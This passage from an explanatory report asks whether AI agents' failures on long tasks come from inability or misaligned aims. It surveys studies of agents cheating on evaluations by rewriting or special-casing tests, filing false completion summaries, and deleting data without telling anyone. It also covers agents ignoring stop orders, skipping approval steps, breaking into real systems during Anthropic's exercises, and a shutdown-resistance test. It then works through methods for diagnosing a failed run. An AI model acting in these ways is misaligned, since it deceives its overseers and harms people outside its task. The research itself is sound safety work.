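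Greenblatt nevertheless expects improvement. In April 2026 he gave a probability of about 70% that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as those on which experts often disagree.

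Some later figures point in the direction he expected. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 is a much more capable model, so it may have had fewer problems to hide in the same work. Greenblatt's forecast concerns tasks that would strain it.

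### Cheating on long tasks

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On tasks that take a person more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs illegitimate, according to Metavert. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes these as runs in which the agent "had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated". METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

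These cheats were counted as successes, so anyone looking only at visible failures would miss them. Suppose 50 of 100 long runs pass. At a rate of 16%, eight of those passes are fake, so 58 runs lack an honest success. Even if none of the 50 visible failures involved cheating, cheating would still account for about 14% of the 58.

Cheating can also make it impossible to say how hard a task was for a model. Metavert reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A 40-hour job is three and a half times as long as the lowest estimate, so an honest failure would be no surprise, but it is less than a sixth as long as the highest.

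### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

Researchers can measure cheating more cleanly by removing any chance of honest success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. It told models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests conflicted with them, so a model could pass only by cheating. Some models rewrote the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

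On altered tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when researchers had changed one expected result and 54% of the time when they had instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. One possible reason is that a single changed result is easier to mistake for what the user wants. That would be an honest failure, although the benchmark would count it as cheating. Contradictory tests may also be harder to pass by cheating.

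Two further results support the idea that models cheat because they are stuck. Letting models resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, though extra attempts also give a model more chances to cheat successfully. Most of the cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 disappeared when the researchers let models give up honestly by flagging a faulty task and stopping immediately. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

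Newer models also cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Opus 4.6.

| Impossible tasks | Instruction against cheating | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer by its screen | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer by its screen | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

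Greenblatt describes the 20% figure as similar to the rates of earlier models, but it is about half of Opus 4.6's rate. Because no model can do these tasks honestly, the improvement can't come from the tasks being easier for Mythos Preview. That makes it better evidence of a change in the model's tendencies than a lower cheating rate on ordinary tasks would be. Real work is rarely impossible, though, so these percentages are a poor estimate of how often the models cheat on tasks that are hard but possible.

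### The same difficulty, different rates

How often a model cheats depends on much more than the task's difficulty. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible problems in ImpossibleBench when the instructions were loosely worded, but on 1% when they strictly told it to stop and report any faulty test. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated on 33%.

Instructions were less effective in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37% of the passes. On average, the models passed about 42% of the time, but only 26% of the time without cheating. The sternest warning cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

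The widest comparison of recent models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
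|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences in honesty do not explain all of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, because every model got the same scenarios, and a scenario that is hard for Gemini 3.8 Flash may be easy for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is fairer to compare Astra with Fable 5.2, since the two together lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Fable 5.2's rate is five times Astra's, but the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable 5.2, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

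Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broad. In one of its examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This was a mistake if the agent had no way to know that anyone needed the file, but if it knew, it put its own task ahead of the other team's work.

More capable models do not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. Rogero notes that more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models, and in a report by the coding company Cursor, except for GPT models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. ImpossibleBench counts a cheat only if it passes the tests, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails can look honest.

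Difficulty alone doesn't determine how often models cheat. The best evidence is ImpossibleBench, where the tasks are equally impossible for every model but cheating rates still differ. Training, instructions and having an honest way to give up also seem to affect the rate. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is only partly reassuring, because Thaman found that some models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder ones.

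### Incompetence that comes from training

Some failures that look like inability may also be behavior the model learned in training. Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming. Or the child may have been wearing a hat, and the drone had learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them and all the civilians were bareheaded. In that case, better aim would make the drone more dangerous.

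The blog post applies the same reasoning to language models that make up facts. Training rewards correct guesses but not "I don't know", so models learn to guess even when they could recognise their uncertainty. The post also counts many coding failures as misalignment, such as rewriting tests so that they pass, because the model could easily have left the tests alone.

A reader objected that this makes the word too broad, because if any departure from what people want is misalignment, then so is an ordinary software bug. The reader thought the concept was useful because it picked out machines that behave as if they were hostile. The objection has some force. A drone that aims only at soldiers but mistakenly identifies them by their hats would shoot the same child, and on Christiano's definition it would be aligned but mistaken. If both drones learned that the child was a civilian, only the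 mistaken one would hold its fire.

Made-up facts can also combine inability with misalignment. A model guesses because it is unable to answer, and it presents the guess as knowledge because training rewarded confidence. If it could have said that it was unsure, presenting the guess as knowledge is an alignment failure under Leike's definition. A more capable model wouldn't need to guess on that question, but it might still bluff on a harder one.

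Greenblatt likewise accepts that some of the failures he lists may be innocent mistakes that more capable models would stop making. Opus 4.6 left far fewer jobs badly unfinished than Opus 4.5 had. He attributes this mostly to its larger context window, which let it do more work before the problem appeared, and thinks the underlying tendency improved only moderately. A fault's disappearance in a more capable model does not prove that incompetence caused it, because the new model may no longer get stuck on that task.

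## How to find the cause of a failed long run

Before anyone examines a failed run, the best guess about its cause comes from how often each cause occurs on similar tasks. If inability makes a system fail at rate *a* and a wrong aim makes it fail at rate *m*, the share of failures due to a wrong aim is about

*m* / (*a* + *m*).

Suppose a wrong aim spoils 2% of runs. When a model's time horizon is one hour, inability spoils 50% of one-hour tasks, so a wrong aim causes about 4% of the failures. When the horizon reaches twelve hours, inability spoils only about 16% of one-hour tasks, on the success curve used earlier, and a wrong aim causes 11% of the failures. If the user then moves up to twelve-hour tasks, inability again spoils 50% of them, and the share of failures caused by a wrong aim returns to 4%.

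These figures assume that *m* stays at 2% on the harder tasks. If hard tasks also lead to more cheating and *m* rises to 10%, the share on twelve-hour tasks is 17%, so a failure there is more suspicious than one on a one-hour task. Moving from one-hour to twelve-hour tasks roughly triples *a*, so inability becomes a likelier explanation only if *m* less than triples, staying below about 6%.

The formula also gives each failure a single cause, but causes can combine. Suppose that in 100 runs, 42 fail from inability alone, two from a wrong aim alone, and eight because the agent got stuck and then faked a result. Inability contributed to 50 of the 52 failures, or 96%, and a wrong aim to ten, or 19%. Wang, Bai and colleagues allow for overlaps when they classify failures, since in one run an agent can forget a constraint, rely on a false assumption and compound earlier mistakes. *CARE* (2026),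 which describes a method for improving customer-service agents, recommends replaying a failure while changing the model, its instructions or its tools one at a time. If that does not isolate the cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown".

That label may be needed often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that, for about 27% of the problems it identified, the log was not enough to determine the cause.

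### What each test can show

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. A simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should stop a confused model, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around it. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues call the search for the cause of such behavior "model incrimination", though it can also clear a model of suspicion. Several tests can help, but none is decisive alone.

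Rerunning the whole task several times shows whether the agent can do it at all. If some attempts succeed, a missing skill cannot explain the failure, which leaves a slip or a wrong aim. As we saw earlier, error-incoherence does little to distinguish between these two.

An investigator can also give the agent the failed step alone, in a fresh context. If it fails again, it probably lacks the skill. If it succeeds, something about the long run made the difference, but that could be the agent's earlier errors, the length of the context or pressure to finish. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models corrected it rose by 23 to 93 percentage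 points. An agent with no wrong aim can therefore overlook a mistake in its own work that it would catch elsewhere.

Making a task easier should reduce honest failures, while an agent that always pursues a wrong aim should keep failing. But an agent that cheats only when stuck will also do better, because it gets stuck less. To detect that kind of cheating, the investigator can keep the difficulty the same and change the instructions or incentives, for example by letting the agent report that it is stuck. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used this approach in the shutdown experiment described earlier, where clearer instructions stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting. That is evidence against a drive for self-preservation, but the model may have misread the original instructions or cared too much about finishing.

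The place to look for the cause is the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Misreading a table at that point is probably an honest mistake, while knowingly skipping a required check probably is not. However, an investigator who focuses on an honest first error can miss a later attempt to hide it.

The investigator should also ask whether a deviation raised the agent's score or made the work look finished. There is no particular reason to expect either from an honest mistake. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, similarly classes rewriting failing tests instead of fixing the code as an alignment failure, and reasoning badly from correct premises as a failure of logic. This question can make honest agents look dishonest, though, because the mistakes they fail to catch tend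 to be ones that let their tests pass.

Finally, the investigator can compare what the agent reported with what it did. A false report is suspicious, but ordinary weaknesses can also produce one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent called Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. Ash had nothing obvious to gain, and the paper attributes the behavior to the fact that language models often fail to abstain when they should.

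A report that contradicts something the agent had seen is more informative, but even then the cause can be unclear. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and found that in 21% of them the agent ran a check that displayed the fault but did not fix it in any of its four submissions. The agent might not have understood the output, or it might have understood and submitted the work anyway.

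### The tests applied to one run

Suppose the agent that moved the billing records took 200 steps. At step 40 it assumed that every customer has one account, although some have several. At step 170 a check showed that the old and new totals differed, and the agent widened the margin of error until the check passed. It wrote in its summary that all the tests pass, but half the reports are wrong.

The company wants to know whether a wrong aim contributed to the failure or whether inability was the only cause. With *m* at 2% and *a* at 50%, the odds of a wrong aim start at 1 to 25. For each test, the company estimates how likely the result would be if a wrong aim contributed, and how likely it would be if inability was the only cause. It divides the first estimate by the second to get a *likelihood ratio*, then multiplies the odds by this ratio to update them. The percentages in the table are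 invented.

| Test and result | Chance of this result if a wrong aim contributed | Chance if inability was the only cause | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a wrong aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reruns: four succeed | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 to 25 |
| Step 40 in a fresh context: correct | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.2 to 25 |
| Easier version with fewer tables: succeeds | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.8 to 25 |
| Decisive error: step 40, with no gain to the agent | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 to 25 |
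| Look of success: the agent widened the margin | 40% | 5% | 8 | 3.2 to 25 |
| Report: the summary omits the change | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 8 to 25 |

Odds of 8 to 25 mean a 24% chance that a wrong aim contributed. Step 40 is the decisive error, because correcting it would have fixed the reports. An investigator who stopped there would have recorded an honest mistake and put the chance of a wrong aim below 2%.

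The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If *m* on such hard tasks is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 5 and the same evidence raises the chance of a wrong aim to 62%. The rate of cheating on hard tasks therefore matters more here than any test except the one at step 170.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the earlier results. An agent that sincerely believed the difference in totals was due to rounding would widen the margin and might see nothing to report. The omission is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the agent had known the totals were wrong.

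The company could test the rounding explanation by restarting the agent at step 170 with the check's output changed to rule out rounding as the cause of the difference. An agent that had made an honest mistake should then look for the real cause. Suppose the agent instead widens the margin again in most reruns, and that this result is five times as likely with a wrong aim as without one. The probability of a wrong aim then rises from 24% to 62%, or from 62% to 89% with the higher starting probability.

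### Locating the decisive error

In the billing example, the company already knew which steps to examine. Finding them in a real log is much harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for measuring how well AI models can do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that require research or web browsing. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

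Under one definition, a step in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one would make the run succeed, assuming that the earlier steps stay the same and the later actions are also correct. The earliest such step counts as the cause of the failure.

Read literally, this definition can pick out a mistake that the agent later repaired, because everything after the correction is assumed to go right. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting only errors still unrepaired when the run ends.

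Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the decisive step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for choosing a step at random. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

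Results on the same dataset have since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the exact step 52.7% of the time. Its method maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The method correctly chose step 16. With the same underlying model, the best of the three 2025 methods found the exact step 31.5% of the time, so much of the improvement comes from the tracing.

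Scores can look much better on failures that researchers created by inserting an error into a run. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of such failures but in only 27.1% of natural ones from another dataset. Its system compares words and word fragments between steps, so inserted errors may leave traces in the wording that natural errors do not. The runs with inserted errors are also short, averaging 7.5 steps.

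Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 long natural failures, averaging 156 steps. Their best method found the exact step 24.1% of the time and the responsible role, such as planner or executor, 51.1% of the time. Always naming the most common role for each task type would have been right 40.3% of the time. The five other methods they tested found the exact step in 30 to 36% of the Who&When failures but in only 3 to 13% of these longer ones. The tasks also differed, so length may not explain the whole drop.

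Long runs are harder to diagnose partly because the error and its consequences are far apart. In half of these runs, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error. One travel-planning agent treated a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights, and its later checks missed the mistake, including one that corrected a different part of the budget. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a run typically goes wrong at a single step, which then affects every later step. A reader of the log sees dozens of wrong steps, most of which followed reasonably from what came before.

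Finding the first wrong step in a run is harder than recognising that a given step is wrong. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error 65.8% of the time.

People disagree about these cases too. When two of Zhang, Feng and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Compared with that level of agreement, a score of 24.1% is less poor than it first appears. Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin of the failure earlier than the experts' decisive step in 37 of 88 runs from Who&When. They were looking for the first harmful departure, while the experts were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, so both labels could be right.

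These methods can be useful even when they are wrong about individual runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system. A company could use such results to decide which part of its system to improve, but it would need better evidence before blaming one agent for a particular failure. Even a method that always found the step where an agent went wrong would not show why the agent made the mistake.

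### Rerunning the agent instead of reading its log

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished log cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. A model and human labelers can agree well on the cause, as they did for Wang, Bai and colleagues, and still both mistake a side effect for it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp think that before researchers claim something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, they should restore the agent to a point in the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They might repair an earlier error, attribute a statement to a different source, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or insert a new error. This method shows what the agent would do next, whereas Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition assumes that every later action is correct. Because agents behave differently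 from run to run, researchers would usually need to repeat each version many times.

A saved state may leave out something that affects how the run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. When they restored the saved states, the continuation differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% rate of tool failure and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate. The copies had identical contents and agreed with one another, but they differed from the original because the saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too removed all the differences. The final scores never changed, so a researcher who compared only the scores would have missed the problem.

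Some states cannot be restored. If the billing agent emailed customers during its run, the company can replay the agent's decisions in a simulation but cannot recreate the customers' real replies. The agent might also behave differently because it notices that the replies are simulated.

### A misjudgment classed as misalignment

Anthropic has used most of these tests on its own models. In several cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find hidden information on fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation.

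In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported a fourth incident and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now considers the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

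The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence that the systems were real.

However, the comparison is weaker evidence of bias because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original model often did not address the question. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access. An agent that trusts its instructions will reasonably need more evidence to conclude that they are wrong.

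Editing the run gave better evidence. Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to a harmful plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model said the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. If the false belief that the systems weren't real had been the whole cause, weakening it should have made the action rarer. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned that plan. It seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain that the harm was real, whereas a careful agent would have stopped at a serious possibility.

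The model's answers also suggest that it was not weighing the evidence fairly. In some reruns, it admitted a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was private. But Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answers, so they may not reflect what the model believed.

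Another result could be explained by inability about as well as by a wrong aim. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise just before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This might happen because the model gives too little weight to the limits or because it loses track of instructions as it works.

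The other incidents had somewhat different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. A notice denying permission cut the rate at which it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, so its mistaken belief that it had permission explains much of its behaviour. It was still careless, because it almost never questioned that belief.

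In another incident, an internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic let it end the task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down. This suggests that pressure to finish drove its behaviour, rather than a wish to do harm.

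Whether such a misjudgment counts as misalignment depends partly on the definition. Shah and colleagues class harm as a mistake when the system does not realise it is causing harm, and Anthropic did not establish that Mythos 5 knew. Christiano's definition also allows an aligned assistant to misread a situation. But operators who set a contained exercise do not want outsiders harmed, and an assistant that shared their concern would have checked for that risk. A hunter who fires at a moving bush without looking may have no wish to shoot a person, but still shows little care about the risk. The misjudgment more clearly counts as misalignment on Leike's definition, because the tests with separate copies suggest that the model could have judged its situation better than it did.

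Better reasoning does not seem to steadily reduce a model's tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what it is already doing. One would expect it to if the tendency were a fault in the model's reasoning and not in its goals, as it arguably is in people. In Anthropic's results from a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Opus 4.6. Training models to accept failure when they met a legitimate obstacle seemed to help more. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final version.

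This evidence favours misalignment but does not settle the matter, because knowing when to stop is also a skill. The 82% figure is hard to interpret too, because in most of those runs the model said, correctly this time, that its surroundings were simulated.

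## What task difficulty does not excuse

Even when inability explains why a project failed, it may not explain the worst thing the agent did while working on it. Suppose the company had told its billing agent to keep the old database until somebody had checked the new one, and the agent deleted it at step 180. Moving the records correctly may have been beyond the agent, but it could have kept the old database simply by not deleting it.

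### The task and the step

An agent that slips on 0.1% of its steps will probably slip at least once in 1,000 steps, but few of those steps can do permanent damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer interface were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, a 1,000-step run contains about eight irreversible actions. If the agent slips equally often on every kind of step, it gets at least one of the eight wrong in about 0.8% of runs. If a company found irreversible damage in 8% of runs, ordinary slips would explain only about a tenth of those cases.

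A long run can make an easy step harder, though, because the agent has to remember an instruction it received much earlier. This seems to have happened when an agent worked on Summer Yue's inbox. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until told to. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which software replaces an agent's history with a shorter summary, and that the agent "lost my original instruction" as a result. That explains why the agent started deleting email. But it kept issuing commands to clear out old email over the next few minutes, while Yue sent messages including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Compaction is a poor explanation for ignoring orders that had only just arrived, unless the software had not yet passed them to the model.

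In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they keep the task but lose the rules. They gave five models ordinary jobs in a simulated workplace, such as handling a refund or restoring a failed service. Every job could be finished within the rules, but partway through, a tool appeared that the agent had no authority to use. When the researchers left the rules out of the agent's summary, agents broke them in 62% of 250 runs. When they put the rules back into the summary and changed nothing else, no agent broke them. In one job, the summary included the goal of repairing a service and the earlier version to restore, but left out the need to wait for a manager's approval, and agents went ahead without approval in all 25 runs.

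This is good evidence that forgetting can cause serious violations by agents that would otherwise have behaved well. But one model broke the missing rules in 92% of runs and another in only 30%. Some models are evidently more cautious than others about drastic steps that nobody has forbidden, so a lost rule is only part of the explanation. In a separate experiment on six other jobs, agents broke the rules in 9% of runs when the forbidden tool was available and the rules were still in their context.

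An agent can become less likely to follow a rule even when it can still read it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a list of formatting rules and then a long conversation about a computer fault. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Compliance with prohibitions fell in three of the four models with detailed results, while the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule. Models may follow a ban on deleting data more reliably than a ban on bullet points, but Gamage did not test this.

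Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately, so their experiment does not show how often agents lose them. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives a rough estimate from a test with 20 project decisions, of which 91% survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. Ordinary defaults replaced the lost decisions, so a project that required an older version of a programming language would end up using the current one. If rules disappear independently at that rate, an agent with three rules will still have all three after three rounds only about 10% of the time.

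Forgetting is therefore a real form of inability, but a long task does not make it inevitable. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether the system preserves information for later steps. Software can store the rules separately from the summary and show them to the agent again, which restored compliance in Gamage's tests. An agent could also reread the rules before each of its eight or so irreversible actions with little extra work.

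To judge the billing agent, the company should check what was in the agent's context when it deleted the database. If the instruction to keep the database was no longer there, the software is at fault and the model has a fairly good excuse. If the instruction was there and the agent's reasoning mentioned it, the length of the project does not excuse the deletion.

### Failures on easy tasks

Capable systems also fail at tasks that are easy for nearly everyone, which rising difficulty cannot explain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

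The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Repetition alone can produce a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right on all of four independent tries only 89% of the time.

These five models solved every group of questions at least once, so they had at least some of the ability needed. Their errors still count as competence failures because the models could not answer reliably. A wrong aim is also an unlikely explanation, since miscounting mugs would not further one.

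Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 image questions that are easy for people. It filtered out ambiguous questions, which makes it less likely that the models merely misunderstood what they were asked.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so it leaves out every question that all five got right each time. But even rare errors matter when an agent reads many images. Over a run of 30 screenshots, an agent that misreads 3% of screenshots will misread at least one about 60% of the time.

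Incompetence remains a plausible explanation for some failures even when nobody has assigned a harder task, because ability is uneven. A defender of the harder-tasks reply could say that counting mugs is hard for a model, even if it is easy for a person. METR found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight, which supports this. But the defence is circular if the only evidence that a task was hard is that the model failed it. It needs separate evidence, such as the model's success rate on similar pictures.

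Such evidence can make the excuse quite specific. The billing agent has a good excuse for misreading the old tables if it learned how they fit together from a scanned diagram, even though a person could read the diagram in a minute. The excuse is much weaker if the agent had a plain text description.

This source of failure may also disappear as models improve, whereas people can keep finding harder tasks. Kelly and colleagues measured the gap between the share of groups a model solved at least once and the share it solved consistently. The gap was 80 percentage points for the least consistent model and less than eight for the most consistent.

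### Knowing when a task is too hard

An agent that cannot do a task can still ask for help, decline, stop partway or report its doubts. Inability is therefore a better excuse for returning no result than for presenting a wrong one as correct.

The difference matters a lot to users. The earlier user lost 15 points per task on average with an agent that succeeded 30% of the time. If the agent were no better at the tasks but could tell which ones it would fail and declined those, the user would check only good results, gain 90 points from each after subtracting the effort of checking, and average 27 points per task. Users would then have reason to offer it even harder work, since they would lose little when it refused. Harder tasks keep producing wrong results only if systems are poor at recognising which tasks they will fail.

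Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before starting work, may affect the results.

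Claude Code's reasons for stopping also suggest that it was mostly uncertain about what the user wanted. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Other common reasons were to gather test results, get passwords or ask for approval. The common reasons Anthropic lists do not include doubt about whether Claude Code could do the work. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent could ask twice as many questions and still ask about a smaller share of them.

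In more direct tests, models predict whether they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, but Claude models improved from one version to the next.

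The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose tasks of which the model could do about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, came to accept only about half the contracts, and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.

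Experience within a single task did not help much either. Barkan and colleagues had models work on real software bugs and asked them after every action how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, partly because their confidence slowly rose on tasks they were going to fail. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as models became familiar with the task. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

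Agents can still overestimate their success after finishing a task. In the worst case reported in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model asked after its tasks predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%, a gap of 55 percentage points.

If an agent sincerely expects to succeed at a task it can't do, its poor self-assessment is a second competence failure. Barkan and colleagues' contracts provide some evidence of sincerity, because the models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. A model that was only overstating its chances would have claimed high confidence and then turned down the bad contracts. Sonnet 3.5 came closest to this, since it accepted far fewer contracts while its stated confidence fell only a little. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion, but the model may also have stated more confidence than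 it acted on.

Even sincere overconfidence can come from training that rewarded confident answers. On Leike's definition, that overconfidence would be an alignment problem if the model could have judged its chances better. An investigator could test this by showing the model its own work, presented as someone else's, and asking whether it will pass. If the answer were much more accurate than the model's original estimate, that would show the model could assess the work but had not used that ability when judging its own chances.

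Some self-assessment takes little skill. Predicting whether two days of database work will hold up is hard, and the billing agent could honestly have got that wrong, but noticing that half the tests never ran only requires reading the log. If the agent noticed this and left it out of the summary, it oversold its work, and the difficulty of that work is no excuse.

### Harmful acts that take little skill

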